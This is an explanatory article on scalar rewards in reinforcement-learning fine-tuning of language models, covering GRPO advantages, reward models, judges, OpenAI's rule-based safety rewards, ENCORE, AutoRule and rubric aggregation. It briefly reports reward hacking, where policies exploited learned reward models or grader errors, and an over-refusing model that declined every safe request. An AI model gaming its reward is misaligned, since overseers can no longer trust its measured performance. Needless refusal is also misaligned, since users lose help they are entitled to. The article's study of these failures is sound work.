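# Scalar reward signals in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models: how weighted rule-based rewards compress feedback and what information is lost

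## How a language model learns from a single score

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a large part of the internet. The model writes responses to prompts, a grading procedure scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this approach in 2022 with scores that represented human preferences, and ChatGPT made it famous. Developers have since used the same method for mathematics, programming, medical advice and long research reports. The score is now often a weighted sum of grades, one for each of several written rules.

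The sum is convenient, but it loses information. A response that is correct but rude can end up with the same total as one that is polite but wrong, and the training algorithm receives only the total. People disagree about how much this matters. Training does less with the total than one might expect, and understanding the disagreement requires knowing what it does.

### One prompt, one training step

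Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because it assigns a probability to every possible response. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy.

Take the prompt "A train covers 180 km in two and a half hours. What is its average speed?" The right answer is 72 km/h. The policy answers four times, and because sampling is random the four answers differ. A program compares each final answer with 72 and returns 1 or 0. (The example is invented, but the procedure is the standard one.)

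| Response | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Divides 180 by 2.5, answers 72 | 1 | +1 |
| 2. Multiplies 180 by 2.5, answers 450 | 0 | −1 |
| 3. States that speed is distance over time, then drops the half hour, answers 90 | 0 | −1 |
| 4. Divides 2.5 by 180, starts again the right way round, answers 72 | 1 | +1 |

The last column drives the learning. Most language-model training of this kind uses a *policy gradient*, which in words is: make each response more likely in proportion to how much better than expected it scored. In symbols,

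$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability the policy gives the response. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* splits the formula into two parts. The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make this response more likely. The multiplier $A$ is a single number for how good the response was. The parameters move along the gradient if $A$ is positive and the opposite way if it is negative.

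Using the raw score as the multiplier works badly. Suppose a grader gives marks out of ten and two responses get 7 and 8. Both marks are positive, so the update makes both responses more likely, by almost the same amount, and the small difference between them shows up only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline from each score makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average direction. The result is called an *advantage*.

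Algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second large model to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped the second model and used the other answers to the same prompt instead. This is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For a group of $G$ responses with scores $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

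$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

For the scores 1, 0, 0, 1, the mean is 0.5. Each score is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. (Software that divides by $G-1$ rather than $G$ when computing the standard deviation gets ±0.87, a constant-factor difference that adjusting the learning rate can offset.) If only the first response had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct response would then get +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58.

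The example uses four responses to keep the arithmetic short. Eight is common in current work, as in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), while *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question.

Two safeguards usually limit how much training changes the model. Clipping stops the push on a token once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a frozen copy of the starting model. Some recent runs omit the penalty. Neither safeguard adds information about what was good or bad in the response.

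### What the policy gets from the number

GRPO discards the level and scale of the scores. A group with scores 0.52, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 produces the same advantages as one with 1, 0, 0, 1. This is harmless if the scores come from a clean pass/fail check, but if they come from a grader and the 0.02 gap is noise, the model gets a full-sized update based on that noise.

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the exact form of the whole update for pass/fail scores. Its direction is the average gradient of the right answers minus the average gradient of the wrong ones. Its strength is the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when $k$ of the $G$ answers are right and is largest when half of them are.

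Now look inside a response. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Multiplying the sum by $A$ multiplies every term by the same $A$. In response 4, the false start and its correction therefore both get +1. In response 3, the good opening about distance and time gets −1, the same as the mistake that ruined the answer. (The original GRPO also averages over a response's length, so each token in a long response has less weight, but all tokens within a response still have equal weight.) *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a bottleneck in *credit assignment*, working out which parts of a rollout caused its success or failure.

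The misplaced blame tends to average out over many samples. A sound opening appears in more successful rollouts than failed ones, so the updates it receives add up to a positive total, while a habit of dropping half hours receives mostly negative updates. The update is mathematically guaranteed to be right on average, but there is no guarantee about how many rollouts the averaging takes.

PPO gives each token its own advantage by using a second model to predict the eventual reward from that token onward, but these advantages are estimates learned from the same final scores. DeepSeekMath also describes a variant of GRPO in which a model grades every reasoning step. Still, the usual baseline in the recent experiments is plain GRPO, which gives the whole response one advantage.

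When all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing from the group, and the computing time used to generate it is wasted. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers has this outcome with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight answers, that is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44%, using eight answers per problem on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates.

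Weak models fare worse on hard tasks. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that 83% of rollouts scored zero when a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a set of programming exercises. Some of those programs were partly correct, but pass/fail scoring gave them zero too. The figure should not be taken as typical of training in general because the model was very small, but the mechanism is the same at any size. Exact ties are rarer when the score can take many values, which is one practical reason to add up several criteria.

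### Where the score comes from

Nothing so far depends on who or what does the grading. In practice there are three main sources.

The oldest of them in this field is a *reward model*, a language model that people have retrained to output a score in place of text. The training data are comparisons: an annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The usual assumption, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

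$$P(y_1 > y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If one response scores a point higher than another, it has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The records don't include the annotators' reasons, so choosing a response for its accuracy leaves the same record as choosing it for its tone.

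A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer matches or a program passes its tests. Lambert's online RLHF Book dates the term to the Tülu 3 project in the autumn of 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 model popularised the approach soon afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reward for the R1-Zero version as an equally weighted sum of two rewards, one for accuracy and one for putting the answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs. Such exploitation, where the measured reward rises without the quality it was meant to measure, is called *reward hacking*.

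For the many tasks that have no answer key, developers use a *judge*, a language model that reads the response and grades it. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) uses a 14-billion-parameter judge that scores each response from 1 to 10, then rescales the score to between 0 and 1. In one condition the judge is given a reference answer. In another it is given a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for that prompt, but still returns one overall score. Other systems grade each criterion separately and add up the weighted results, as *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) does for research reports.

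All of these are stand-ins for true quality, which nobody can compute. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls the score that training maximises a *proxy reward* to distinguish it from that true quality. An answer key for arithmetic is a very close proxy, closer than a judge's mark for a piece of medical advice.

### Why the algorithm needs a number

The policy gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, and the update multiplies that list by $A$, so $A$ has to be a number, such as 0.8 or −1. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives "Good start, but the code can be more efficient" as an example of typical real feedback, and the gradient cannot be multiplied by a comment like that. The baseline needs numbers too, because a group of comments has no mean or standard deviation.

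The algorithm requires only a score from the grader. *REAL* (2026) describes the reward as a scalar weighting factor on the gradient, and the derivation assumes that the reward does not depend on the policy's parameters. The grader can therefore be a black box, such as a person, a compiler, or another company's model. This largely explains why the method spread to so many tasks.

Training on a single score discards everything else the grader produced. A judge often writes a paragraph of reasoning before giving a score, and Luo and colleagues note that training typically keeps only the score. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, arrange training methods by how much of the original feedback they keep, from the full critique down to one scalar. They add that language-model judges can produce scores so easily in bulk that losing the other feedback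 is increasingly worthwhile. This family of algorithms needs a number, but other training methods can use the text itself.

### Three claims that often travel together

People who object to scalar rewards may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One objection to combining criteria with a weighted sum is that a high mark for style can offset a low mark for safety, whether or not anyone wanted that trade-off. A developer who accepts this objection can switch to another formula, such as one that sets the whole score to zero when a safety check fails, but the policy would still train on a single number.

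One objection to scalar rewards is that no single number can express a goal, whatever formula produces it. This contradicts the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, who holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a scalar signal. Luo and colleagues question the hypothesis with an example of two critiques that might both become 0.8, one of a redundant but correct response and the other of a compact response full of typos. The example shows that nobody can recover the critique from the number, but not that the number misrepresents the goal, since someone could reasonably consider the two responses equally good.

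Even a goal that a score can express perfectly could take an enormous number of rollouts to learn. The usual argument is that each score carries little information. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes pass/fail rewards and preference labels as providing "a single bit of information per rollout". A pass/fail score carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a 5% success rate it carries about 0.29 bits, and the essay *bits per sample* argues that for most of training the information density is far lower than in supervised learning. A mark from 1 to 10 could carry at most about 3.3 bits, which is still very little for a response of thousands of tokens.

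Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that R1-Zero's entire training run of 5.3 million rollouts supplied roughly 5.3 million bits, fewer than the number of parameters in even a small add-on to a large model. The company tested the idea by freezing a model and training only such add-ons with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The smallest add-ons did as well as training every parameter. This fits the view that the model receives very little information from rewards, although it doesn't settle how useful that information is.

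*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative post, argues that the little information a reward carries is very useful. Reinforcement learning often brings strong gains in as few as ten steps, which next-token prediction practically never does. According to the post, this is because most of the bits in next-token prediction concern tokens with no bearing on success, whereas the reward's few bits all concern the task. The post acknowledges that the model must already be close to the wanted behaviour, because so few bits cannot teach it a language from scratch. It also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the reward specifies the goal perfectly, which the other two claims dispute.

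## How developers turn written rules into a weighted reward

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely and to answer harmless ones. It can write this down as guidelines, but the training algorithm needs a number for each response. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI turned its guidelines into numbers. The models are old by now, but OpenAI wrote in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used such rewards since the launch of GPT-4 and planned to keep using them.

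The usual alternative was a reward model trained on human comparisons. These comparisons are expensive to collect, and a change in the guidelines can make existing ones useless. Annotators also fill gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. When OpenAI had people rank replies to requests about self-harm, some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

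### From guidelines to yes/no questions

The guidelines sort requests into categories within four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) and assign each category a type of response. A *hard refusal*, for someone who asks for malware, is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A *soft refusal*, for someone who asks about methods of suicide, also acknowledges the person's emotional state and gently encourages them to seek help. The third type is to comply. Some requests of this third type only look alarming, such as a request to classify a hateful text. (Mu and colleagues call the guidelines "policies", which has nothing to do with *policy* in the sense of the model in training.)

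Mu and colleagues broke the guidelines into *propositions*, which are true-or-false statements about a response. One proposition is that the response contains a short apology, another that it criticises the user's morals, and a third that it contains disallowed content. They had noticed that language models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they rate a response against a long set of guidelines.

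A second language model, the grader, checks each proposition. It reads the prompt, the response and a few worked examples, and can answer only yes or no. The score comes from the grader's probabilities for those two words, so a slightly preachy refusal might get 0.4 for judgemental language.

The grader had to be large to be accurate. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand and compared the grader's answers with their own. The smallest grader averaged 43.8% accuracy, worse than a coin toss. The next two sizes averaged 68% and 75%, and the largest 93.6%. These figures may be slightly high, because the researchers had also used the 518 responses to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader's accuracy varied by question, from 99.6% on threatening language to 82.9% on whether a response was a complete and accurate answer. The latter was its lowest score, and of all the questions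 on the list, that one is the closest to a judgement of overall quality.

The proposition scores are *features*, the inputs to the reward. Each type of response has its own list, with 15 propositions for hard refusals, 18 for soft refusals and 13 for compliance. Five more features, the same for every type, give the probabilities that the response as a whole is ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical or disallowed. The total is therefore 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

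The reward is a weighted sum, but the class features that go into it combine propositions in a way that a plain sum could not. Mu and colleagues calculate these features by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescaling the five results to add up to 1. A product of probabilities is close to zero whenever one of them is, so a refusal that apologizes perfectly but also contains a threat gets almost no credit for being ideal.

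### Fitting the weights to rankings

The total reward for a response $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score on feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons between responses to harmless requests.

OpenAI chose the weights by fitting them to rankings. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four responses to order. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one response that does what the user asked. The researchers had specified the faults, so they knew the right order without consulting annotators. The fitting procedure then looks for weights that make the total reward reproduce that order, by minimising a *hinge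 loss*. For a pair in which response $a$ should rank above response $b$, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,a)\bigr)$$

It is zero if $a$ leads by at least one point, and otherwise equals the shortfall.

In a hypothetical example with only two features, a user asks for malware. Response A refuses with a brief apology, and response B refuses with a lecture about the user's morals. The reward model scores B higher.

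| | Reward model | Ideal | Judgemental | Total with weights 0, 0 | Total with weights 0.8, −0.8 | Total with weights 1, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Response B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.04 | −0.2 |
| Loss | | | | 1.4 | 0.12 | 0 |

With both weights at zero, B scores 0.4 higher than A. The loss is the amount by which A's lead falls short of 1, so it is 1.4. A scores 0.8 higher than B on the first feature and 0.8 lower on the second, so raising the first weight or lowering the second reduces the loss at the same rate. With weights of 0.8 and −0.8, A ranks above B, but its lead is only 0.88, so some loss remains. With weights of 1 and −1, the lead is 1.2, so the loss is zero and this pair no longer affects the weights.

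The real procedure averages the loss over all the pairs. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts per type of response were enough. The reward model alone could not distinguish an ideal refusal from a rude one, or either from a response with disallowed content. After they added the rules, a worse response outscored the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for compliance when they used the largest grader. With the smallest grader, the figure for compliance was 33%.

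The weights depend on the order of the responses, not on how much worse one is than another. A lecturing refusal must score at least a point below a clean one, and working malware must score at least a point below the lecturing refusal. Most people would consider the second gap much bigger, but the rankings don't include that information. The policy's updates do depend on the size of the gaps, so part of what the policy learns about seriousness comes from how the weights happened to be fitted.

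### What the trained models did

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first used the helpful-only reward model. For the second, OpenAI added safety comparisons by experienced annotators to the reward model's training data. The third used the helpful-only reward model plus the rules. Researchers from the team then judged responses to 283 prompts that called for compliance and 70 that called for a hard refusal, without knowing which model had written each response.

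| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is low if either of them is low. The rule-trained model's lead over the human-data model is far larger than the margin of error, but its 1.3-point lead over the helpful-only model could be chance, given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The difference between those last two models is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, found no unsafe content in 85.7% of the helpful-only model's responses, 95.2% of the rule-trained model's, and 98.8% of the human-data model's.

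Whether the rule-based model did better therefore depends on the F1 score, which treats needless refusals and disallowed content as equally bad. A developer who would accept a dozen needless refusals to avoid one set of bomb instructions might well choose the human-data model, which produced no disallowed content in the human evaluation.

The rule-trained model also scored highest on OpenAI's internal automated tests, with an F1 of 94.4 against 92.1 for the helpful-only model and 91.1 for the human-data model. These results are less trustworthy because the tests reuse the propositions from training, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's errors might also have exploited them in the tests. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may be correlated, though the test prompts were new and the tests did not use the fitted weights.

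### What preference data loses

The human-data model in the table is OpenAI's second attempt, made after the first refused every safe request in the evaluation. OpenAI had asked annotators for diverse responses to each prompt but had not specified how many safe prompts should come with an example of a bad refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had one, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The reward model gave refusals nearly the same score as helpful answers, even though the safety data made up only 1% of its training set. OpenAI repaired the data by adding refusals from a list of about 50 as low-ranked responses to safe prompts.

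Mu and colleagues use this episode to argue that turning instructions into preference data also loses information. The instructions can be clear, but the reward model learns only from the examples, so it can miss whatever they leave out. With rule-based rewards, any needless refusal during training lowers the policy's reward. This is a fair argument against assuming that human comparisons preserve the nuance that rules discard. Still, the fault lay in how OpenAI had collected the data, and better instructions might have prevented it. The rules also took a lot of manual work, since the researchers had to rewrite the grader's instructions repeatedly.

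Rule-based rewards suit safety training because safe behaviour, as OpenAI defines it, separates into explicit propositions that a grader can easily judge. OpenAI acknowledged that essay quality doesn't separate this way, and suggested that for such tasks rules could enforce things like avoiding slang while a reward model based on human feedback handles overall coherence. The policy would still receive the sum of the two rewards.

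### Setting the weights by hand

Mu and colleagues also tried weights that nobody had fitted. They used only the five class features and gave an ideal response 1, one with flaws of style 1/3, an unacceptable or illogical one −1/3, and a disallowed one −1. In a second run they multiplied all of these by ten. The results below are for a smaller model on the internal automated tests. (The table in the paper's appendix seems to have its safety and over-refusal headings the wrong way round, so the columns here follow the discussion in the text.)

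| Weights | No disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Refusals in the ideal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| By hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1 |
| By hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |

Fitting changed the F1 score by only about one point, with standard errors just under one. In the last two rows, the rules had the same weights relative to each other and the F1 scores are almost identical, but one model refused in the right style 68% of the time and the other 3%. Multiplying the rule weights by ten changed only how much the rules counted relative to the reward model. That balance is itself a weight, and a developer can easily overlook it when deciding whether an apology should count for more than a disclaimer.

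### Weighting rules by their reliability

Fitting weights requires examples in a known order. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method called ENCORE, which gives more weight to rules that seem more reliable. Li and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score about 70,000 pairs of responses from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules. Scores for some rules clustered around a few values, while scores for others were spread across the range. The standard measure of this spread is *entropy*, which is highest when every score is equally common. People had already preferred one response in each pair, so Li and colleagues checked how often each rule agreed with them. Rules with higher entropy tended to agree less often, with a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and agreement across the ten rules.

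The weight of rule $k$ falls with its entropy $H_k$:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how sharply a rule's weight falls as its entropy rises, and Li and colleagues use 2. If there were only two rules, with entropies of 0.5 and 2, their weights would be about 0.68 and 0.32. A very large $\tau$ makes all weights nearly equal.

Li and colleagues tested ENCORE's weights on the safety part of RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. With ENCORE's weights, the better response received the higher reward 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for equal weights, 84.2% for random weights, and 86.0% for weights chosen by a small trained neural network. Nearly all of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%, while accuracy on three of the others hardly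 changed. Li and colleagues did not train a policy on the weighted reward, so it is unknown whether the weights would improve a policy's behavior.

Li and colleagues prove that a high-entropy rule gets almost no weight when the weights are learned from preferences, but they assume that such a rule rates better and worse responses alike. High entropy doesn't guarantee this, because a rule could spread its scores evenly from 0 to 1 and still score every better response above every worse one. Conversely, a rule that almost every response satisfies has low entropy and gets a large weight, although it rarely separates two responses. Li and colleagues consider constant scores unlikely in practice, and the correlation they found suggests that entropy worked as a guide for their rules. But entropy is a guide to reliability, and the most important rule can be hard to grade.

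The ENCORE paper's survey of earlier work wrongly lists OpenAI's method, which fits its weights to rankings, among those with equal weights. The paper's comparison with equal weights therefore doesn't show that ENCORE would beat weights fitted to rankings.

### Extracting the rules from reasons

All of this assumes that someone has written the rules. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, point out that writing them takes expertise and money, and that companies have published few of their rule sets. They instead have a language model infer the rules from recorded preferences.

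Extracting the rules takes three steps. First, DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, receives two responses and a label showing which one was preferred, and it justifies the choice. Next, it lists the general rules that each piece of reasoning relied on. Finally, it merges duplicates and near-duplicates, which shrinks the list to 1–2% of its original length. For their main experiment, Wang and Xiong used 256 examples from UltraFeedback, a large collection of preferences generated by language models.

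During training, a small Llama model makes a yes-or-no judgment on whether a response satisfies each rule. The rule-based reward is the fraction of rules satisfied, so all rules have equal weight. Wang and Xiong multiply this fraction by 10, subtract 7.5 and add the result to an ordinary reward model's score. The subtraction cancels out in GRPO, the algorithm they use for training. The factor of 10 sets the balance between the rules and the reward model, the same setting that had such a large effect on refusal style at OpenAI.

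AlpacaEval 2.0 has a judge compare a model's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model won 21.6% of the time, compared with 15.1% for plain GRPO with the same reward model and 16.8% for the best baseline, a version tuned to control length. Gains were smaller on the other tests. On a test set from UltraFeedback, the win rate against the starting model was 77.2%, compared with 76.1% for the best baseline. On MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations, the second-turn score rose from 7.38 to 7.83 and the first-turn score fell from 7.98 to 7.88.

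The AlpacaEval result is harder to interpret because the judge could pass a response on any rule only if the response was also concise. The length-controlled baselines suggest that brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement, but they don't isolate the effect of the extracted rules.

The judge was also fairly noisy. When Wang and Xiong asked it the same question 100 times with random sampling, it gave its more common answer about 83% of the time, compared with slightly more than 50% for random guessing. Averaging over many rules cancels some of that noise, but the rest remains in the reward.

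AutoRule uses reasons only once, before training begins, to write a list of rules that applies to every prompt. A reason that was decisive for one pair of responses but irrelevant elsewhere either becomes a general rule or is lost when the rules are merged. During training, the policy receives a sum of the rule scores, as in OpenAI's method. A later approach is to write a separate rubric for each prompt.

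### OpenAI's retreat from detailed style rules

In 2024, OpenAI said rule-based rewards could enforce response formats and rules from its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, it retired most of the Spec's detailed style guidance and reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* describes an earlier version with sections on a warm, empathetic conversational style and on formatting, including neat bullet points.

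According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company updated the spec because models increasingly take actions with real consequences and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer. A new subsection explains how a model should use past conversations and other context to work out what someone wants.

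The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, not how it trains for it, so the change is not an admission that weighted rewards failed. But it does affect what a grader would have to check. A grader can easily tell whether a response uses bullet points, but whether it made sensible use of something the user mentioned last week depends on the case, and nobody can write that proposition in advance. A developer could still drop the list of rules and ask a judge for a single overall score. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and is testing new training methods to teach the values.

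In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice. It is still a set of principles for action, whereas the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models emphasises character. Mowshowitz also objects that the material OpenAI retired as style included instructions to love humanity and to be curious. The main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations all support the same answer. Such examples do not teach a model what to do when the five values conflict, as they often do.

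## What adding up the scores removes: a calculation

When two criteria conflict, a weighted sum trades one off against the other using weights that someone chose before seeing the response. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions, each with its own rubric.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (a dangerous excess of acid in the blood) should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of amount). Correcting the acidity that fast is risky, so the reference answer is about 150 mEq.

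Suppose a model applies the formula correctly and then recommends all 780 mEq. The table shortens the published criteria and uses the weights from the training runs, but the response and the judge's reasons are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Correct formula, correct inputs | Met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Recommends 780, about five times too much | Not met |
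| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Gives the full correction as the first dose | Not met |
| Shows the steps, then the adjusted dose | 0.7 | Arithmetic is right, but no adjusted dose follows | Not met |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | All values match | Met |
| Takes the base deficit as a sign for caution | 0.3 | Notes severe acidosis, but no need for caution | Not met |
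| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No mention | Not met |

The grader for *HealthBench*, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, judges one criterion at a time. Under its instructions, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reprints, it gives an explanation with each verdict of true or false, but only the verdict counts towards the score.

Keeping only the verdicts removes the reasons for them. The fourth criterion fails here because the correct calculation isn't followed by an adjusted dose, but it would also fail if the calculation were wrong. A writer told only "not met", rather than "about five times too much", wouldn't know what to change.

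Adding up the weights removes the information about which criteria the response met. It met two, worth 1.7 out of a possible 5.3, so the reward is 0.32. Seven verdicts can form 128 patterns, and nine of those patterns add up to 1.7. In three of the nine, the response meets neither of the two essential criteria, the formula and the dose.

The algorithm then compares the response with others to the same question. If the group's mean is 0.60 and its standard deviation is 0.20, the advantage is −1.4. This number no longer shows whether the response was bad or merely worse than the others. Dividing by the standard deviation can also erase differences between combinations of scores, which matters for the experiments on combining them. Finally, the update applies −1.4 to every token, so the correct formula is penalised as much as the dangerous dose, even though the judge had identified which sentence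 was at fault.

### Different verdicts, same total

Even with only three criteria, a weighted sum can give the same score to a response that meets the essential criterion and one that fails it. If the essential criterion has a weight of 1.0 and the others have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a response that meets only the essential criterion scores 1.0, as does a response that meets only the other two. When Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the medical rubrics, they told it that a response missing an essential item is "invalid", so the second response would be invalid by their standard.

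The bicarbonate rubric has ties like this. A response that recommends 400 mEq but is otherwise perfect loses 1.0 and scores 4.3 out of 5.3. A response that gives the right dose but misquotes the patient's pH and leaves out the comment on the base deficit also scores 4.3. Most doctors would care much more about the dose. More rollouts would not break the tie, because it follows from the reward the developer specified. The developer would have to change the weights or the formula.

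As a rubric gains criteria, more patterns of verdicts share the same total. Ten yes/no criteria have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns, but if each criterion is worth one point, there are only 11 possible totals, from 0 to 10. A total of 5 could come from any of 252 patterns.

The loss can be measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If all 1,024 patterns are equally likely, the full list of verdicts contains 10 bits. The total contains

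$$-\sum_{k=0}^{10} \frac{\binom{10}{k}}{1024}\,\log_2 \frac{\binom{10}{k}}{1024} \approx 2.7 \text{ bits,}$$

where $\binom{10}{k}$ is the number of patterns with $k$ criteria met. Addition has removed about 7.3 of the 10 bits.

Adding up the scores loses less information with real rubrics, because a trained model passes many criteria nearly every time. If each of the ten criteria has an independent 90% chance of passing, the verdicts contain about 4.7 bits and the total contains about 1.8. If all ten always pass or fail together, the verdicts contain at most one bit, and the total preserves all of it.

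Unequal weights reduce the number of ties but usually leave some. The bicarbonate rubric's 128 patterns produce 34 different totals. Clinical experts gave criteria whole-number weights from −10 to 10 for the medical model in *Baichuan-M2* (2025). Ten criteria with such weights can produce at most 101 totals, so many of the 1,024 patterns must share a total.

### A unique total does not help

A developer could avoid ties by choosing weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, which give each of the 1,024 patterns its own total. A total of 5, for example, is possible only if the response met the criteria worth 1 and 4 and no others. The total keeps all 10 bits, so anyone with the list of weights could recover every verdict.

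No step of the policy gradient algorithm uses the total to work out which criteria were met. The weights would also be absurd for most purposes, because the criterion worth 512 counts for more than the other nine combined.

Raising the optional weight in the three-criterion example from 0.3 to 0.31 gives the tied responses scores of 1.00 and 1.01, so each score now identifies exactly which criteria were met. But in a group with a wide range of scores, training still pushes the two responses almost equally hard, because their advantages depend on the size of the scores and are almost the same.

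The number of bits a reward could hold can therefore be misleading. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), a reward stored as a 32-bit number can in theory carry at most 32 bits of information, but a model probably could not extract more than a few useful ones.

### How much a pass/fail reward carries

The calculation is simpler for a pass/fail reward. If the policy passes with probability $p$, the average information in the result is

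$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The table compares this with the information gained from seeing the right answer, $-\log_2 p$. The comparison comes from *bits per sample* and assumes there is only one right answer.

| Pass rate | Bits from pass/fail | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |

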